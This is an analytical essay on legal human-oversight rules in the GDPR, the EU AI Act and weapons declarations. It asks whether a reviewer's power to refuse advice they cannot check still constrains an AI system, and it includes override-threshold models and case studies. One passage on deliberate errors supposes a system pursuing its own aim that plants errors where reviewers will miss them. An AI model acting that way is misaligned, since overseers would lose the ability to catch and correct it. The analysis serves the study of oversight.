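# Legal human-oversight requirements and AI advice that the overseer cannot check

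## Three bodies of law and the question put to them

Human oversight requirements are legal rules that place a person between the output of an AI system and its effect. In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that a computer makes alone. In several declarations on weapons, governments have committed to keeping people in control of the use of force. The literature calls the person who oversees the system an overseer, an operator or a human in the loop, among other names. Here, "reviewer" covers all of these.

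The AI Act also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a fraud-scoring tool to a welfare agency, the firm is the provider, the agency is the deployer, and the official who reads the scores is the reviewer.

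Many of these rules grew out of worry about machines that act without human supervision. But many AI systems only give advice, and some of that advice is uncheckable, meaning that the reviewer can judge it only by deciding whether to trust its source. It is far from clear that a rule requiring a human reviewer still constrains anything in that situation.

### Deciding and advising

Some AI systems make decisions themselves. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, gives the example of traffic systems that impose speed limits and overtaking bans. Drivers must obey a new limit even though no official chose it. Advisory systems instead produce a recommendation, a score or an assessment, and a person then decides. The military literature calls these decision-support systems.

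Baum and Laux distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a process. The person is a gate if the process cannot produce its result without their contribution, as when a computer carries out its suggestion once someone approves it. The person is a switch if the result takes effect by default and they can only step in to stop or change it, as when a computer allows someone a short time to veto. In advisory systems, the reviewer is a gate.

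Lawmakers have understandably thought this safer. If nothing happens until a person acts, that person can notice a mistake, and the affected individual has someone to argue with and later to blame. A rule aimed only at machine-made decisions also lets offices use computers as aids, which most want to do.

But the gate does not guarantee that a reviewer gives the matter any thought, because Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". They also separate a person's causal position from how that person reaches a view. Two reviewers may both have to approve an output, while one forms an independent judgement and the other sees the case only through the machine's representation of it.

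The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, has made a similar point about practice. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that no automated decision-making takes place if a human supervises the system. An advisory system has already chosen which data matter and drawn inferences from them before the reviewer sees anything. If the reviewer then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Frequent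 agreement does not prove deference, since officers who thought hard about every case would also often agree with an accurate tool. The EDPS advises deployers to presume automation wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, but it does not say that advisory systems are automated decision-makers, and it offers no legal interpretation.

### Data protection law, from 1978 to the GDPR

The legal line between deciding and advising goes back to France in the 1970s. The government was planning a database, SAFARI, that would link its records on every citizen through a single identifier. In March 1974, Le Monde reported on it under a headline about hunting the French. According to Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté*, the government then renamed the project and set up a commission that worked in public, and the commission's September 1975 report led to a bill.

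The SAFARI scandal was about files. Automated decisions were a more distant fear, which according to Djeffal came partly from reports of "crime coefficients" in the United States. The parliamentary report on the bill acknowledged that human decisions could be fallible too, but expressed concern that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would flee responsibility "in the face of the computer".

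Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), set two rules for decisions that involve an assessment of human conduct. Courts could not base such decisions on automated processing that yields a profile of the person. Administrative bodies and private parties could not use that processing as the *sole* basis for theirs. A judge therefore could not use a computer's profile even as advice, while a welfare office or a bank could, provided that something else entered into the decision. The law took effect in 1978, and Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces the country's first standards for public algorithms to it. Morocco and Senegal later adopted the same stricter rule for their courts.

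When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it took over the second French sentence and left out the one about courts. The 1995 Data Protection Directive then obliged every member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions. In 1992, as Djeffal quotes it, the Commission had warned that people who take decisions might give a computer's result more weight than it deserves, because it looks "objective and incontrovertible". This is a fair description of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias affects people who receive advice, but the rule that the Commission offered in response covered decisions taken by the machine alone. The rule addresses the danger only if a decision still counts as solely automated when a human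 defers completely to the machine, and commentators still disagree about how much competence or actual influence the human must have.

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 to replace the directive, could have closed the gap. The European Parliament's draft would have barred profiling with legal or significant effects from resting "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final compromise kept only "solely", so the GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only when no human is meaningfully involved. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise the practice. Lanna notes that the last exception let national legislators permit what French law had previously forbidden. Where a decision rests on a contract or consent, *Article 22* guarantees the person at least human intervention and a chance to state their view and contest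 the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in the SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### The AI Act and the weapons debate

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, by contrast applies its main duties to high-risk AI systems, which it identifies by their intended purpose. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In addressing automation bias, the article expressly mentions systems that supply recommendations for human decisions.

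The GDPR and the AI Act can therefore require different things of the same person. Lawyers widely read the GDPR rule as requiring a human to approve decisions before they take effect, while Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone outside the process who is ready and able to correct it. A welfare officer who approves fraud findings may have to fill both roles, watching for failures in a system that has already shaped the officer's view of the file. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a problem for designers to solve.

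The debate on weapons began around 2013, over systems that would select and attack targets without human intervention. It came to center on "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real and informed control over the use of force. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces this idea through mostly voluntary commitments, including guiding principles that a UN expert group agreed in 2019 and a US political declaration of 2023. The idea also has an implicit basis in existing international law on accountability. Governments broadly agree on the principle but have not made clear what quality of control is enough.

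Advisory systems entered this debate indirectly. Militaries use them to find patterns in large bodies of data and to suggest targets or courses of action. The most widely reported cases are the US military's Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In all of these cases, personnel still formally decide on the use of force. Bode argues that their presence alone does not ensure the quality of human control, because speed, complexity and automation bias weaken it.

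### What a reviewer is for

Whether a provision works depends on what the reviewer is supposed to achieve, which legislators seldom specify. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that regulators might want a human to play in an automated process. Some, such as slowing the process down or saving someone's job, have little to do with good decisions. Writing about the military debate, Bode blames the poor quality of control partly on vagueness about its goals. Four purposes matter most for advisory systems.

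The first is to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to detect fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and, when no reply came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. In cases with a human reviewer, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. Review probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

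A human reviewer may also serve to show respect for the person affected. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio trace the GDPR's rules to the conviction that human dignity should rank above machines and economic efficiency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, a decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it, a view the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called anachronistic. In the weaker version, the human must do something useful for the individual, such as listening to an objection or considering unusual circumstances. An officer who listens to a claimant and explains the result may satisfy the strong version and part of the weaker one without knowing whether the fraud score is right.

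Human oversight can also serve a separate purpose, accountability, by giving courts, auditors and voters a named official to question. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so shields the system and the people who built or bought it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering because the new navigation system displayed this in type too small to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, though he had not been in a position to prevent the collision, and later installed a modified version of the same system on other destroyers.

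The last purpose is to keep humans in power, able to set a course, refuse one or stop a system, which matters even when the system's advice is excellent. This is not one of the nine roles, though it overlaps with the human as a backstop who can stop a failing system. *Recital 73*, a passage of the AI Act's preamble available from Mishcon de Reya, similarly calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator. A reviewer with an unlimited right to refuse may hold this power in full and still be very bad at catching errors.

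### Three cases

In the benefits case, a welfare agency's system compares a claim with past frauds and flags it to an officer as probably fraudulent. The officer decides whether to stop the payments. Other files are waiting, but the officer could open the bank statements or phone the claimant. A mistake can cost one household its income, and that household can complain.

In the targeting case, a system combines intercepted calls, location data and drone video, and recommends a person or a building as a military target. A commander approves or refuses, perhaps within minutes. The commander cannot inspect the target in person, and much of the supporting evidence arrives through the same system. A wrong approval kills people, and the strike may destroy evidence of the error.

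In the budget case, which involves no emergency, a system that has for years forecast growth and tax revenue better than a finance ministry's own staff recommends a ten-year plan for taxes, spending and borrowing. The minister decides whether to adopt it. The staff can check the arithmetic, but when they disagree with a forecast, their record suggests that they are wrong. The results will emerge over a decade, by the end of which the minister will probably have left office, and nobody will see how the rejected alternatives would have turned out. The plan affects everyone in the country without singling out any individual.

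Suppose the reviewer in each case cannot tell good advice from bad. For the welfare officer, does the law treat a decision that merely follows the score as human review, and does it require anything more? For the commander, does approving a recommendation they cannot test amount to meaningful human control? For the minister, do any of these provisions apply, and what use is a right to refuse the plan to someone who has no better one?

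## When advice cannot be checked, and what a right to refuse it is worth

Advice is uncheckable for a reviewer who, with the time, knowledge and tools available before the decision, can judge its correctness no better than by relying on their trust or distrust of its source. Suppose a welfare officer marks some of a system's fraud flags as doubtful and later learns which flags were wrong. If the marked flags were wrong no more often than the unmarked ones, the officer's doubts did not help identify the errors, and the flags were uncheckable for that officer. A colleague with more time and a telephone might have checked the same flags easily.

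### Opaque, unexplained, rushed and expert advice

AI advice can be easy to check even when it is opaque, meaning that nobody can see how the system arrived at it. If a system proposes two factors of a very large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them. Transparent advice can also be hard to check. If a ministry published every equation in its forecasting model, readers could follow each step without learning whether the equations will still describe the economy in eight years.

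An officer who is given only a score, with no reasons, can still check it against the bank statements. Reasons help only a reviewer who can test them, since otherwise they are just more advice from the same source.

Sometimes a reviewer could check the advice but lacks the time. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. It also cites studies of self-driving cars in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. People facing such deadlines cannot check the advice they get. The organisation can fix this by allowing more time, but that would not help the minister in the budget case, who already has months.

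Laypeople also cannot check most of what a surgeon or a structural engineer tells them, but they benefit from the fact that other surgeons and engineers can. The budget case is harder because the system forecasts better than the people who would normally check its advice.

### Checking the answer, the reasoning or the source

A reviewer might check whether an answer is right, whether the reasoning supports it, or how often its source has been right before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* draws a related distinction between assessing an issue for oneself and assessing the reliability of those who testify about it. The first two checks are ways of assessing the issue, and the third is a way of assessing the source. When a reviewer cannot check the advice itself, only the third is possible.

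Mathematics offers an unusually clear case of a result that can be checked even though nobody can read the reasoning behind it. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line and forty hours a week would take more than twenty years. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent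 checks. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result doesn't have to trust Claude, but still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

No program can do the same for a ten-year budget. A computer can confirm that the columns add up and that the revenue figures follow from the stated assumptions, but it cannot confirm that birth rates, energy prices and taxpayer behavior will match those assumptions. The minister will find that out only long after signing.

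Claims about the future become checkable in time. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, gives the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in April 2130. Most people alive in 2000 could only guess whether a prediction of it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. A statement is "esoteric" if a novice cannot assess it and "exoteric" if a novice can, and the same statement can change from one to the other. If an adviser keeps making esoteric statements that later prove true, the novice can infer that the adviser has some expertise, without learning how it works. Luck is a poor explanation for correct answers when there were very many possible ones, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

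This reasoning works well for the budget system's annual forecasts, which become exoteric every year, when non-experts can check them against the results. It works badly for the ten-year plan, which yields one result a decade and little to compare it with. Goldman's novices can verify a repair or a medical treatment because they see treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but there is no second copy of the country on which to try the ministry's own plan. The system's record also comes from a somewhat different task, predicting revenue under a given policy rather than choosing the policy.

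### What else an outsider can go on

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, and discusses four other kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials or appraisals from people who know the field, and signs of interest or bias. The paper is about human experts who contradict each other, and a reviewer with a single AI adviser has less evidence than a novice in that situation.

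A novice who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, since trained debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Language models produce them about almost anything, so fluency is even weaker evidence when it comes from an AI system.

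Agreement has a precise condition attached. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and expert Y then agrees. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes is equally likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong. The two probabilities then cancel out of the calculation, and a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation is correct when the two probabilities are equal, but a novice seldom knows whether they are. A minister who puts the same question to two AI systems trained on similar data has the same problem.

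Interests are easier to look into. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. A welfare agency can similarly ask whether the provider of its fraud tool earns more when the tool flags more people.

All of this evidence raises or lowers a reviewer's trust in the source as a whole. Someone deciding case by case needs to spot the one bad recommendation among many good ones, and the evidence seldom helps with that.

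### When a reviewer should override

Suppose a system's advice is wrong at a rate e. The reviewer looks at each recommendation and flags those that seem mistaken. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer flags, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer flags as well. Out of all recommendations, a fraction e × d are then both wrong and flagged, and a fraction (1 − e) × f are correct and flagged. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding on a flag pays only when more of the flagged advice is wrong than correct:

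e × d > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as d/f > (1 − e)/e.

With an error rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The table compares two reviewers of such a system over 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer who is right 70% of the time | Selective reviewer |
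|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice flagged (d) | 70% | 60% |
| Correct advice flagged (f) | 30% | 2% |
| Ratio d/f | 2.3 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 35 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations refused | 285 | 19 |
| Accuracy if every flag leads to an override | 70% | 96.1% |

The reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees with the system in 320 cases, and the system is right in 285 of them, or 89 percent. Acting on those disagreements would lower accuracy from 95 to 70 percent, so this reviewer should defer. The selective reviewer catches fewer errors but raises few false alarms. Even though this reviewer's judgment is very good, accuracy improves only modestly, from 95 to 96.1 percent.

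In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn lawmakers about the MABA-MABA trap, the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The name comes from engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also mention that it is awkwardly circular to ask people to monitor systems built to outperform people. The 70 percent reviewer shows how badly this can go even when the human is conscientious and usually right.

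However, mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If acting on wrong advice is k times as bad as refusing correct advice, the threshold falls to (1 − e)/(e × k). In the benefits case, following a false fraud finding can take away a household's income, while refusing a correct one lets a dishonest claim continue. For someone who considers the false finding ten times as bad, k is 10 and the threshold falls to 1.9, so the 70 percent reviewer should now refuse flagged advice. Deferring every time leaves 50 errors, each counted as 10 units of harm, for a total of 500. Overriding all flagged advice leaves 15 of those errors and adds 285 wrong refusals, each counted as 1 unit, for a total of 435. Accuracy still drops to 70 percent, but most of the remaining mistakes are the less harmful kind.

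For strictly uncheckable advice, d equals f and the ratio is 1. At a 5 percent error rate, the reviewer should then override only if k is above 19. But if k is that high, the reviewer should refuse all the advice, because unflagged advice is just as likely to be wrong as flagged advice. The only useful decision is therefore whether to use the system at all, and that depends on its error rate. In MIDAS, the Michigan system whose fully automated fraud findings were wrong 93 percent of the time, the threshold for k would have been about 0.08. Rejecting every accusation unread would have improved matters, but the error rate came from a later audit.

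### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes there are only two options, so refusing wrong advice always produces the right result. This fits the benefits case well enough, since a claim is either fraudulent or not. It doesn't fit a budget, because a minister who correctly rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one among many alternatives. If the plan the minister chooses instead is right only a quarter of the time when the system is wrong, the threshold at a 5 percent error rate rises from 19 to 76.

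It also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's. The table gives the first reviewer 70 percent accuracy whether the system is right or wrong. But the same misleading document may mislead both. If the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time overall but only 40 percent of the time when the system errs, the ratio d/f drops from 2.3 to about 1.4. A commander who sees a target mostly through the system's own display should expect a similar drop.

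Systematic error can help the reviewer. Suppose a fraud tool is wrong about 41 percent of the self-employed claimants it flags, because their income is irregular, and about 1 percent of everyone else it flags. If a tenth of the flagged claimants are self-employed, the overall error rate is still 5 percent. The threshold for the self-employed is only 1.4, so the 70 percent reviewer should override the tool on their claims and defer to it on the rest. This policy raises accuracy to 96.1 percent, the same as the selective reviewer achieves. But it depends on someone having found the pattern, and a single officer going through files one at a time probably won't.

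Deliberate errors are much worse than random ones. Someone who tampers with a system, or a system that pursues its own aim, can place errors where the reviewer is least likely to notice them and where most is at stake. Good advice on a thousand minor questions is then little evidence about the one that matters, because past advice is a guide to new advice only if the same method produces both. No value of e estimated from past cases protects a reviewer against this.

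### Deference and automation bias

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the 70 percent reviewer who approves everything from a system with a 5 percent error rate does not show automation bias, because the system is reliable enough to justify deferring to it. The selective reviewer who approves everything does show automation bias, and ends up with 11 more mistakes per thousand than necessary. An observer who counts approvals cannot tell the two reviewers apart, because both approve every case.

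Asking what would change the reviewer's behavior is more informative. If the error rate rose to 40 percent, the threshold would fall to 1.5 and the 70 percent reviewer ought to start overriding. Whether the reviewer would do so on learning the new figure shows whether the earlier deference was rational. The EDPS misses this distinction when it applies "automation bias" to anyone who accepts an output primarily because an automated system produced it, which can be an excellent reason if the system's record is good enough.

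A similar problem affects the best-known test for sham review. Wagner defines quasi-automation as the use of people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process, and proposes seven criteria for recognizing it. These are the person's time, qualifications, liability and support, whether they must adapt to the system or it to them, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the decision. Wagner adds that the person should also use this authority regularly, and that someone who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency.

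This is a reasonable guide to how much control a person has, but it would do harm as a target. If an agency told the 70 percent reviewer to override a tenth of all recommendations, and the reviewer chose at random from the flagged ones, about 89 of every 100 overrides would replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy would fall from 95 to about 87 percent. Even the selective reviewer should override fewer than 5 percent of recommendations.

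The budget case shows a further gap. The minister has ample time, qualified staff, full access to the model and unquestioned authority, and so easily meets most of Wagner's criteria, but may still never have a good reason to depart from the plan. A process can become quasi-automated because the adviser is better than the person it advises, even if nobody is lazy, hurried or badly trained.

### Whether the adviser in effect decides

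These results suggest a stronger claim, that an adviser whose advice nobody can check is really the one making the decision. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The law gives the reviewer a power to refuse the advice.
2. That power limits the adviser only if the reviewer has grounds for refusing that do not come from the adviser.
3. When advice is uncheckable, the reviewer has no such grounds.
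4. Refusing is costly, so a sensible reviewer accepts.

The outcome is then whatever the system recommended, and the reviewer's signature affects only who appears to have chosen it.

The legal power to refuse advice is often weaker than it looks, though without it the adviser has even more control. The EDPS recalls that in 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed but could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Wagner describes border police who receive the names of suspicious passengers from a system that analyzes airline records. Officers may in theory ignore a name, but Wagner considers it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police use each search to test the system's hypotheses. This judgment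 is based on conversations with people who know the work, not on a count of cases.

Whether a reviewer needs independent grounds depends on the reviewer's role. According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, a person who justifies decisions needs insight into them but no power to change them, and a person who merely absorbs liability needs only to be present. An officer can listen to a claimant or slow down a hasty process without being able to test the fraud score. But a reviewer does need independent grounds to control the content of decisions, which is the kind of control at issue here.

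The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates why the grounds have to be independent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts how a relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the emergency pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut the pumps off. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted. The operators had a reason for their override, but it was based on misleading instrument readings.

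The three cases differ in what grounds the reviewer has for refusing the advice. Reviewers often have information that the system lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a tool that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a patient who refuses transfusions because he or she is a Jehovah's Witness. The physician need not understand the estimate to see that it does not apply to this patient. A welfare officer may know that a claimant was in hospital when the agency's letters went unanswered, and can usually find out more by telephone. If the officer has time to call, the advice is checkable. A commander may have heard from a patrol that a family moved into the building that morning, but will often have only the information the system supplies. The minister may know that parliament will never pass one of the taxes in the plan,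 but has no information about the economy over ten years that the system lacks.

If the system is usually right, most refusals make the outcome worse. Refusing may also harm the reviewer personally. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. This fear can stop even a good reviewer from refusing. Suppose the selective reviewer's employer punishes a wrong refusal twice as severely as a missed error. For that reviewer, k is now one half and the threshold is 38. The reviewer's ratio of 30 is below that threshold, so never refusing is now safer for the reviewer.

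Approving the advice does not reliably protect the reviewer either. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. The operators at Three Mile Island had intervened, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error, paying much less attention to the control room's design or to the plant managers who had skimped on maintenance. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had failed to intervene.

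Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident. The public learned of the overdoses given by Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, nearly two years after the first one, when the manufacturer was already considered at fault. If this pattern holds, a commander who approves a mistaken strike is more exposed to blame than a minister whose plan disappoints slowly. Elish's article covers public perceptions of blame in a handful of well-known accidents, mostly in the United States, so it does not establish who would be legally liable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the reviewer's control, and that UK and EU law should assign responsibility in ways that avoid scapegoating people for them. Wagner would tie liability to agency, and would extend the rules on fully automated decisions to cases where a person merely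 rubber-stamps the output.

### Doctors, goals and rare vetoes

The argument holds even though people already follow doctors and engineers whom they cannot check, and nobody concludes that engineers rule the country. In most consultations the doctor does in effect choose the drug, but the comparison shows that such an arrangement can be acceptable. Patients defer within a narrow field, to someone whom other doctors have trained and certified, about treatments whose effects they will often feel within weeks. Goldman points out that credentials carry weight because they ultimately rest on the judgment of established experts, some of whom have shown results that laypeople could verify. Deferring to an AI system that diagnoses skin cancer could be justified in much the same way. The budget system, by contrast, advises on nearly everything a government does, its results come late, and no human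 expert can certify it.

Another reply is that people still choose the goals. The minister decides how much debt, unemployment or inequality to accept, and the system only works out the means. This reply has a lot of merit. Baum and Laux describe a form of human control that they call anticipatory, in which a person sets limits and priorities before the system operates and revises them after seeing how it behaves. The person then has to judge whether the range of permitted decisions is right, which they may be able to do even if they cannot judge each decision. A minister could rule out any cut to pensions, or ask for separate plans that give different weight to growth and equality.

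But goals and means are hard to keep apart over ten years. Few people have a fixed view on how much unemployment to accept for lower debt. They form one by learning the downsides of each option, and here the system estimates those downsides. If it overstates the downsides of protecting pensions, the minister may freely give up that goal because of that error. Choosing the goals still gives the minister real authority, but that authority is weakest where the goals conflict.

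The last reply is that even a veto used once in a decade can matter. Suppose 10,000 recommendations include 500 ordinary errors, which each do one unit of harm, and one catastrophic error, which does 1,000. A reviewer who stops only the catastrophe prevents twice as much harm as one who stops only the ordinary errors. The reviewer need not be an expert to do this if the catastrophe is obvious, as when a targeting system recommends striking a hospital full of patients. The prospect of a veto may also make a provider more careful, provided that refusals tend to fall on bad advice, since random refusals give the provider no reason to improve.

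This is the most successful of the replies because it shows that advice can be uncheckable in ordinary cases but checkable at the extremes. A right to refuse then sets an outer limit on what the adviser can bring about, but does little about errors within that limit. A minister can recognize and reject a plan to stop paying doctors, but not a plan that will leave the country 5 percent poorer in ten years than the best alternative would.

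## Which advisory systems the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, whether an advisory system is high-risk depends on what the provider built and marketed it to do, regardless of whether anyone can check its advice.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Software that only gives advice can still be an AI system under the Act, because the legal definition covers machines that infer from their input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). An AI system is high-risk because of either the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it.

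The product route covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the law. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, narrowed this route in July 2026. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, optimize performance or add convenience do not count. A system that warns a crane operator about an unsafe load would probably still qualify. One that suggests a faster way to lift the load probably would not, even though its advice could also hurt someone if it were wrong.

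Most advisers to officials and managers would come in by the other route, Annex III. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, the Act covers only the specific uses listed in Annex III. Many of these are advisory, including systems that help judges, estimate whether someone will reoffend, assess the reliability of evidence or score a borrower's credit. France's 1978 law barred judges from using computer profiles of people in their decisions, whereas the AI Act lets courts use such tools if they meet its requirements.

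Whether a system is covered can depend on an entry's exact wording. The credit-scoring entry covers assessments of "natural persons", so it excludes a system that rates companies from their balance sheets. The entries on public authorities also cover systems used on an authority's behalf, so a welfare agency cannot avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to run its fraud checks.

### The exemption for systems with little influence

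Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk, on the grounds that a system poses no significant risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if its system meets any one of four conditions. The table gives examples based on the European Commission's.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt under that condition |
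|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Ranks documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed report | Replaces a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
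| Preparatory task | Points an officer to the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome or evaluates the case |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability, behavior or economic situation. A customs tool that scores a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile people. The person profiled can also be the reviewer. The draft describes a recruitment tool that cannot be exempt because it evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for unusual hiring decisions.

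According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. It can support the exemption only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. Under the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, a fraud score is therefore subject to the same requirements whether an officer reads it or a computer acts on it.

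The draft interprets all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It is strictest about preparatory tasks. A system that provides general background information may qualify, but one intended to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does not, because it "plays a decisive role". The draft thus assumes for legal purposes that such a system strongly shapes the result, which the previous section argued only for advice that the overseer cannot check.

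This is too broad as a description of how people behave. An officer who can easily check a recommendation, and often rejects it, is not letting the system decide. But providers have to classify a system before they put it on the market, before anyone knows how officers will respond to it. If advice that reviewers treat skeptically were exempt, the exemption would depend on a prediction by the company that benefits from the exemption. A fixed rule is easier to enforce, though it also covers some harmless systems.

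The draft is more lenient about systems that select information. It suggests that a tool may be exempt if it gives a benefits officer references to legal provisions and internal guidelines without analyzing the case. If that tool omits a hardship rule the officer doesn't know about, the claimant may lose money, just as if the tool had recommended refusal. The draft does address this risk for evidence, since a tool that ranks documents to evaluate them, or hides some of them, is not performing a narrow procedural task.

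A provider might also try to split an advisory system into parts that look harmless on their own. One program could extract figures from bank statements, a second could compare them with past frauds, and a third could write a summary for the officer. The European Commission would assess these programs together if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to such an output.

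The provider first assesses whether its own system is exempt. If it concludes that the exemption applies, it must document why and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. If nobody challenges a wrongly claimed exemption, the system's users have no high-risk duties, and the reviewer gets none of the support Article 14 is meant to provide.

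### General-purpose assistants

Providers define a system's intended purpose in their instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works reasonably well for a fraud detector, but less well for a general-purpose assistant, which can both draft speeches and rank job applicants.

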